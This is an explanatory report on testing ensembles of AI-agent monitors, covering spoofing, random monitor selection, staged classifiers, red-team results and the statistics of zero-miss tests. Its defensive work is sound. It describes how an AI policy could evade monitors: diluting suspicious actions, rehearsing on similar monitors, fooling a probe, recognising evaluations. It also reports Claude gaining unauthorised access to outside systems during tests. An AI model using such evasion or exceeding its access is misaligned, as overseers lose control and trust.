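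### Scores that extra activity cannot lower

Many detectors weigh harmless-looking evidence against suspicious evidence, so an attacker can lower the suspicion score by adding harmless activity. A monotone detector prevents this because added activity can only raise its score or leave it unchanged. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva et al., 2018) applies the idea to logs of running programs, which resemble an AI agent's record of actions, so that new log lines never lower a program's score.

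*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents a monotone detector for Android malware. The detector gives each feature of an app, such as a permission the app requests, a value on each of 200 scales. It then takes the highest value on each scale and adds these up with weights that cannot be negative. Adding a feature to an app can raise these highest values but never lower them, so it cannot lower the total.

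Five attackers tried to evade the detector by adding up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each app. None succeeded, not even the one with full knowledge of the model. That attacker evaded a version that allowed negative weights 96.5% of the time. Ruling out negative weights lowered the detector's F1, a score that rewards catching malware and penalises false alarms, from 48.1% to 38.4%, because harmless evidence could no longer count in an app's favour.

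A monotone AI monitor would have the same weakness. A user's permission to delete a file could not lower the danger score of the deletion. The score could also never fall during a session, which would tend to cause more false alarms in long harmless sessions than in short ones.

The guarantee still holds when monitors are combined. If no monitor's score can fall when the agent does something extra, neither can their sum, median or maximum. But the guarantee covers only additions, and Herzog and colleagues describe removing suspicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem. It also depends on the choice of features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that an attacker can reduce the proportion of one kind of content by adding other content. An agent could therefore add harmless commands to lower the share of its commands that are suspicious,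 but this would not lower a count of the suspicious ones.

### Choosing a monitor at random

Sometimes an operator can't run every monitor on every case. Suppose it can run only one of three, and the adversary can choose among three attacks, each of which evades exactly two monitors.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | Caught | Escapes | Escapes |
| Attack 2 | Escapes | Caught | Escapes |
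| Attack 3 | Escapes | Escapes | Caught |

If the operator always runs monitor A and the adversary knows this, the adversary uses attack 2 or 3, and the operator catches 0%. If the operator instead picks one monitor at random with equal probability, they catch each attack 33% of the time. Unequal probabilities would be worse, because the adversary would choose the attack that only the least-used monitor catches. Running all three under the any-alarm rule catches 100%. Neither random selection nor running all three catches an attack that escapes every monitor.

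A one-in-three chance of detecting each attack can still make a long run of successful attacks unlikely. If the operator draws a new monitor each time and stops the adversary at the first alarm, the chance of ten successful attacks in a row is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%. Random selection also avoids the build-up of false alarms under the any-alarm rule, because if each monitor flags 5% of harmless cases, a randomly chosen one also flags 5%. But the adversary must not be able to tell which monitor is running before it acts, because it could then choose an attack that the monitor misses.

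In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues studied image classification as a game of this kind. They proved that no fixed classifier is best against every attack, and that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. The proof assumes that attacking has at least a small downside for the adversary, such as a risk of detection. In their experiment, a random choice between two classifiers gave the right answer for 55% of attacked images, compared with 42% for adversarial training, the standard defence, which trains a single classifier on attacked images.

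Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, disputed the experimental gain. They argued that the attack used in the test was unsuited to random selection because it targeted an average of the classifiers, and could fail even when another attack would have fooled one of them. They built ensembles by the same method and tested them with a more suitable attack. The table shows one typical result.

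| Defence | Test attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---:|
| Random choice of two classifiers | Earlier attack | 61.1% |
| Random choice of two classifiers | Attack suited to random selection | 40.7% |
| One classifier with adversarial training | Standard attack | 45.7% |

When Dbouk and Shanbhag used the stronger test, the random ensemble always did worse than the single classifier across five network designs and four image collections. The theorem still holds because it guarantees only that some better mixture exists, and the method might not have found one.

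Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three classifiers that each withstood about 87% of the attacks designed for either of the other two. If an attack always fooled its target but fooled the others only at that rate, a classifier chosen at random would be correct about 58% of the time (the average of 0%, 87% and 87%). The stronger attack reduced accuracy to 15%, so it must often have fooled several classifiers at once. As in He and colleagues' experiment on combined image detectors, attacking one member at a time made the ensemble look more robust than it was.

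The following year, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when random selection between two classifiers helps. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be their error rates under attack. Let *d* be the share of cases in which an attacker can fool either classifier, but no single attack fools both. Random selection beats the better classifier only if *d* is greater than the difference between *e*₁ and *e*₂. Equal chances are then best, and the error rate is

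½ × (e₁ + e₂ − d)

With error rates of 50% and 54% and *d* = 20%, random selection lowers the error rate to 42%. If the second classifier's error rate were 75%, the operator should use only the first. This explains why the earlier ensembles failed, since their second classifier had almost no resistance to attacks aimed at it.

Dbouk and Shanbhag then trained ensembles specifically for random selection. Their best four-classifier ensemble got 52.1% of attacked images right, compared with 48.7% for one classifier. An ensemble trained by another method also reached 52.1%, but it ran all four classifiers every time. Random selection therefore gave the same modest gain with a quarter of the computation.

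An operator that can run several models may not need randomness. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a fixed majority vote can replace a randomised classifier and retain its performance. The designer draws several random settings in advance, and the resulting versions vote. For monitors, this suggests that random selection is most useful when computing power is scarce.

Operators can also vary the alarm threshold. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes changing it at random each period, so that some periods have fewer false alarms and others limit the damage from a hidden attack. This makes it riskier for an adversary to stay just below the usual threshold, but it doesn't help against behaviour that scores below every threshold.

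### Limiting what the adversary can learn

Operators can give an adversary less to learn from by withholding the scores. Herzog and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much this helps. The table shows how often attackers evaded the non-monotone detectors, averaged across those detectors.

| What the attacker knows | Evades detection |
|---|---:|
| The verdict | 62% |
| The verdict and the features the detectors use | 83% |
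| The verdict, features and score | 61% or 90%, depending on the attack |
| Everything about the model | 96% |

Seeing the score raised the success rate of an attacker that knew the features by at most 7 percentage points. Withholding the score made little difference because the attacker could still add up to 100 pieces of code and see the verdict after each one.

Limiting the adversary's attempts removes more of the feedback, and stopping the adversary at its first alarm removes nearly all of it. Because some alarms are false, the operator also needs a way to investigate alarms with little effort and let harmless agents continue.

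All these limits fail if the adversary can rehearse on similar monitors. It can read its practice monitors' scores, try as often as it likes, and set off alarms that no operator receives, so the limits apply only to its finished attack. McKenzie and colleagues' rehearsed attack on a chatbot succeeded on 33% of requests. An AI policy that did as well would have a one-in-three chance of getting through on its first attempt, before any alarm could stop it.

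An adversary may find it harder to rehearse against a monitor it doesn't know about. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) finds that extra evidence helps a network's defender most when the attacker doesn't know the defender uses it. In the paper's example, a second kind of evidence still helped when the attacker knew about it, but much less, because the attacker changed its behaviour.

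Yun and colleagues' detector did better when it judged images by a score the attack had not targeted, but the benefit varied. Using its second score, it handled 46% of attacked images correctly if the attack had targeted that score and 64% if the attack had targeted the first, a gain of 18 points. Using its first score, it handled 76% correctly if the attack had targeted that score and 82% if the attack had targeted the second, a gain of 6 points. These results are at a 50% false alarm rate, which is far too high for most uses.

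When the adversary is an AI policy, developers also have to keep the monitor out of training. If the monitor never affects the reward, training cannot directly teach the policy which harmful acts that monitor misses. But a withheld monitor built from the same language model as the training monitors may share their mistakes, so a policy that learns to evade the training monitors may also evade the withheld one.

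Developers can also undo the separation by using the withheld monitor to choose between models. Suppose 80% of training runs produce a harmful model, the withheld monitor misses 10% of these, and it never flags a harmless one. If developers do one run and give up if the monitor raises an alarm, they have an 8% chance of deploying a harmful model. If they keep retraining until a model passes, the chance is

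0.08 / (0.08 + 0.20) = 29%

In this example, the developers have given harmful models more chances to pass the monitor, though no single model has learned to evade it. To avoid this, they would have to find out why a model failed before training another, or judge the next model with a fresh monitor.

### Cheap monitors first

Staged monitoring runs a cheap monitor on every case and passes only the doubtful ones to a more expensive monitor. The average cost per case is

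cost of the cheap monitor + share of cases passed on × cost of the expensive monitor

If the cheap monitor costs 1% as much as the expensive one and sends 10% of cases to it, the system costs 11% as much as running the expensive monitor on every case.

Using a low-compute monitor to choose which cases a second monitor checks saves compute but adds a new way to miss harmful cases. When the second monitor makes the final decision, the system raises an alarm only if both monitors flag the case, which is a form of the all-alarm rule. If the first monitor fails to pass on 10% of harmful cases and the second misses 20% of those it receives, the system misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% of harmful cases. The first monitor therefore needs a low threshold for passing cases on. This is practical because passing on a harmless case only uses some extra compute, while a false alarm may interrupt a user.

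Cunningham and colleagues describe how Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers++, a staged system meant to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from earlier versions. Anthropic paid people to try to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

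| System | Relative computing cost | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The first improvement came from judging requests and answers together. A request and its answer can each look harmless alone but clearly harmful together, and no rule for combining two low scores can recover what neither classifier detected. Combining evidence early also helped in the study of encrypted traffic. At a 1% false alarm rate, combining the two kinds of evidence early caught 13% of the malware's traffic, while averaging separate scores caught none.

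The final system's first stage is a probe that reads Claude's activations while Claude writes an answer. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on a smaller Claude model. For those cases, the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% extra computing. An earlier published version added about 23%.

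In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those may have been harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

The probe and the classifier worked well together partly because they made different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, their scores were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two language-model classifiers, and used less compute. This suggests that adding a different kind of evidence can help more than adding a second language model, but the recorded attacks were not adapted to evade the combination.

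The red-team results do involve adaptation. People spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. However, finding one vulnerability rather than five is weak evidence of progress. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities, and would yield one or none about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would yield one or none about 12% of the time. These figures treat the discoveries as independent, and Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some tests.

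The number of attempts by paid attackers may also be a poor guide to how well a system would resist a more capable attacker. The paid attackers made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without finding an attack that obtained detailed answers to every question. Outside experts with automated tools later found one, with substantial effort.

### From human attackers to an AI policy

The savings from staged monitoring should carry over to AI agents wherever a lightweight first monitor can identify the cases that need a closer look. This may be harder for agents than for weapons questions, which concern a few recognisable subjects. Deleting a file can be routine in one session and sabotage in another, so the first monitor might have to escalate far more than 5.5% of cases.

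The red-team results carry over less well to an AI adversary. A person can affect Claude's activations only through what they write, but if the adversary is the monitored model itself, it produces the activations, and training against the probe could change them. The second-stage classifier also comes from the same family as the model it guards, which might help an AI adversary, though not a person, predict the classifier's mistakes.

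On the other hand, the paid attackers could fail thousands of times and keep trying, whereas an AI policy that can't rehearse might have to succeed on its first attempt.

A policy that fools the probe doesn't have to fool the classifier, because the classifier never examines cases the probe lets through. An operator could reduce this risk by also sending the classifier a random 2% of those cases. If the classifier caught 90% of the harmful cases it received, it would catch only 1.8% of attempts that fooled the probe, so the sampling would do little to stop a policy that needs to succeed only once. But over 100 such attempts, the classifier would have an 84% chance of catching at least one. In Anthropic's system, the sampling would raise the share of traffic the classifier examines from 5.5% to about 7.4%.

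## How should an ensemble be tested before anyone relies on it?

An ensemble can be tested by running it on recorded sessions and counting the harmful ones it misses, but this assumes that future sessions will resemble the recorded ones, a property statisticians call stationarity. Biggio, Fumera and Roli argue in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that an adaptive adversary breaks this assumption by changing the cases the classifier faces after the test.

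Their experiment with spam filters shows that filters with similar accuracy on ordinary email can differ widely in how well they withstand an attack. They trained eight filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000, and all eight performed about equally well. Then they simulated a spammer who knew each filter's exact weights and could add or disguise a limited number of words in each message. As they raised that limit, some filters failed much sooner than others, and one was clearly the most robust throughout. Once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter, all the spam got through.

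### Choosing the adversary

Biggio, Fumera and Roli propose a four-step test. The designer describes the attack, works out how it would change the data, builds training and test sets with those changes, and measures performance on them. The description covers the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability, and the strategy that follows from these. The table applies it to their biometric example and to an AI agent.

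| | Biometric impostor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get in as a particular user | Do harm without raising an alarm |
| Knowledge | The user's identity and which traits the system checks | Perhaps the monitors' underlying model, their instructions or past alarms |
| Capability | Fake one trait perfectly | Choose its actions and reasoning, and perhaps change its activations through training |
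| Strategy | Present the fake with the impostor's own other trait | Choose the harmful behaviour with the best chance of passing the ensemble |

The biometric system combined a face and a fingerprint with the likelihood-ratio rule. At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users, it let in 0.1% of ordinary impostors, about 10% of those with a perfect fake face and about 70% of those with a perfect fake fingerprint. A fingerprint matcher used alone, at a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users, would also accept 90% of perfect fake fingerprints, so the face matcher added only a little protection against that attack. The simulated impostor didn't know the fusion rule and received no feedback, so an adversary that optimises against the combined score could get in more often.

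The adversary may also be able to influence the monitors' training data. In a third example, Biggio, Fumera and Roli compared two settings of a program that learns what normal network traffic looks like. The setting that did slightly better on past traffic did worse than the other once an attacker had planted about 1% of the training data. The other setting's performance hardly changed until the planted share exceeded 30%. Developers who retrain monitors on an agent's recorded sessions face a similar risk, because the agent produces part of the training data.

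### False alarms first, then partial spoofs

Developers should set the false alarm budget for the whole ensemble before they measure misses. They can choose the thresholds using one batch of harmless sessions and check them on a later batch. With a 1% budget and 10,000 harmless sessions, they should expect about 100 alarms, and the count would usually fall between 80 and 120. With only 300 sessions, they would expect three alarms but could easily see none or six.

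Next, the developers measure the miss rate with no attack, broken down by type of harm. Then they spoof some of the monitors. With five monitors, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible sets to spoof, from each one alone to all five together. Developers can simulate most of these cases by replacing the spoofed monitors' scores in recorded harmful sessions, then check the simulation by making real spoofs for some of the cases.

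They should also vary the attack strength. The table shows why for five independent monitors, each with a separation of 2. The ensemble uses the sum rule with a 1% false alarm rate and catches 98% of harmful sessions without spoofing. Spoofing shifts a monitor's average score without changing the spread of its scores.

| Monitors spoofed | Possible sets | Caught at strength 0.25 | Caught at strength 0.5 | Caught at strength 1 |
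|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 97% | 96% | 89% |
| 2 | 10 | 96% | 89% | 64% |
| 3 | 10 | 93% | 79% | 30% |
| 4 | 5 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| 5 | 1 | 85% | 46% | 1% |

Half-strength spoofs of all five monitors do more damage than perfect spoofs of two. Testing only perfect spoofs of one or two monitors would therefore underestimate the danger of a mildly convincing cover story that affects all five.

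These monitors are identical, so only the number spoofed matters. In a real ensemble, each of the 31 sets of spoofed monitors can give a different result, and an average would hide the worst one. Spoofs can also differ in strength between monitors. With five strengths and the option of leaving a monitor alone, there are 6⁵ − 1 = 7,775 combinations. Testing them all is practical in a simulation but not with real spoofs.

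### Attacking the whole ensemble

The simulations change scores directly, so they can't show whether any real behaviour would produce those scores. They also assume that spoofing one monitor leaves the others' scores unchanged. The next test therefore needs an adversary to search for actual harmful behaviour that gets past the complete ensemble at its final thresholds.

Testing an ensemble against a weak attack can make it look more robust than it is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences for machine learning classifiers, including several ensembles. Most of the developers had already tested their defences with attacks they considered adaptive, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many of those attacks were incomplete and that each defence needed an attack designed for it. They recommend attacking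 the full defence, or something close to it, and keeping the attack as simple as possible.

They also warn that an attack must pursue a goal that corresponds to success. Suppose three monitors use the any-alarm rule with thresholds of 0.5, and the test adversary tries to lower their average score. It would prefer a behaviour that scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 to one that scores 0.4 on all three, because the first average is lower, even though only the first behaviour raises an alarm. If the search ended with that behaviour, the developers might conclude that the ensemble is more robust than it is.

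Those thirteen defences are from an earlier period, and most protected small image classifiers. Current tests of agent monitoring also rely on people who know the system and have time to study it. METR's *Updates* describes two such exercises from 2026. In the first, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents. In the second, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's internal monitoring. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which shows that skilled people can find weaknesses within weeks. The exercises did not measure how often an AI agent would find and use them.

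Developers can test the attackers as well as the monitors by planting known blind spots in the ensemble. If the attackers find only six of ten, their failure to find any unplanted ones is weak evidence that none exist. Developers can also give the attackers more time or computing power to see whether a low success rate stays low.

### What each monitor adds

To find out whether a monitor is worth keeping, developers can remove it, reset the remaining thresholds to meet the original false alarm budget, and repeat the tests. The next table shows this comparison for three independent monitors under the any-alarm rule, with a 1% budget divided equally. Two are strong monitors with a separation of 3 each, and the third is a weak one with a separation of 1.

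| Ensemble | Caught, no spoofs | Caught, one strong monitor spoofed |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three monitors | 86% | 63% |
| Weak monitor removed, old thresholds | 85% | 61% |
| Weak monitor removed, thresholds reset | 89% | 67% |
| One strong monitor removed, thresholds reset | 68% | 6% |

With the old thresholds, the weak monitor seems to help a little. But removing it also lowers the false alarm rate to about 0.7%. When the two strong monitors get the whole false alarm budget, they catch more harm than they do with the weak monitor included, whether or not the adversary spoofs one of them.

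The weak monitor may be worth keeping even if removing it barely changes these averages, because it may be the only one that detects a rare but serious kind of harm. Two monitors that catch the same acts can also both look useless, since removing either one changes little, but removing both could be disastrous. Developers should therefore remove one monitor and test again before they consider removing another.

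The adaptive adversary also has to develop a new attack each time a monitor is removed. An attack designed for five monitors may waste effort evading the missing one, which would make the remaining four look stronger than they are.

### What 300 clean attempts show

Suppose a test adversary makes 300 attempts and the ensemble catches all of them. If the true miss rate were *p* and the attempts were independent, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when

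p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

If an ensemble misses none of 300 attempts, the developers can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. For *n* attempts without a miss, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

| Independent attempts, no misses | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single miss in 300 attempts raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%. Even a 1% miss rate may be too high if the adversary can try repeatedly. Keeping its chance of escaping below 1% over 100 attempts requires a miss rate of 0.01%, which would take 30,000 attempts without a miss to establish.

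The calculation also overstates the evidence if the attempts resemble one another. If the 300 attempts are variations on ten ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the developers have in effect made only ten attempts, and the upper limit is 26%.

Repeated testing weakens the evidence too. An ensemble with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 attempts. If developers try 20 versions of such an ensemble, each on 300 new attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. They therefore need to test the version they choose again, on new attempts.

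The main limitation of the test is that the miss rate depends on how the adversary chooses its attacks, and more attempts can't remove it. If 0.1% of the attacks that the test adversary might try lie in the joint blind spot, there is a 74% chance that 300 attempts will include none of them. An adversary that can find the blind spot would escape every time, even if the test was carried out correctly and the 1% limit holds for the test adversary.

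Paid attackers made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues described, and none got detailed answers to every forbidden question. If the attempts had been independent, that result would have put the upper limit on the success rate at about one in 190,000 attempts. The limit did not apply to the outside experts, who later succeeded with automated tools.

A search of past records has a similar limitation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. However, the search for transcripts to scan had missed a set in which Claude also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the gap while assembling transcripts to share with METR.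 It then ran a simple filter over about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter selected, and found no further incidents as serious as those four.

### How much outside reviewers rely on monitoring

Developers also use evidence about monitoring to argue that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in part that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that safeguards would probably prevent or limit catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers most plausible. The report rates successful mitigation as only "somewhat likely" for misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive.

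Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mostly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on alignment training or safeguards such as monitoring. They found the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

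Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but METR states that nothing was redacted and that its conclusions did not change. Later reviews may go deeper, because Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's.

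METR (2026) had reached a similar judgement about another risk in May. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It relied on other evidence that the model could not automate this work, including METR's own evaluations.

An ensemble that is safe only because current models have limited capabilities may not be safe with the next model. Anthropic says its assessment is limited because relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale and because models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Both problems affect tests of monitor ensembles. A stronger model may find attacks that the test adversary could not, and a model that recognises a test may not attempt the harm it would attempt in real use. Developers therefore have to repeat the adaptive test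 for each more capable model. They also need people or other models to actively try to get harmful behaviour past the monitors, because watching what the model does when left to itself isn't enough.
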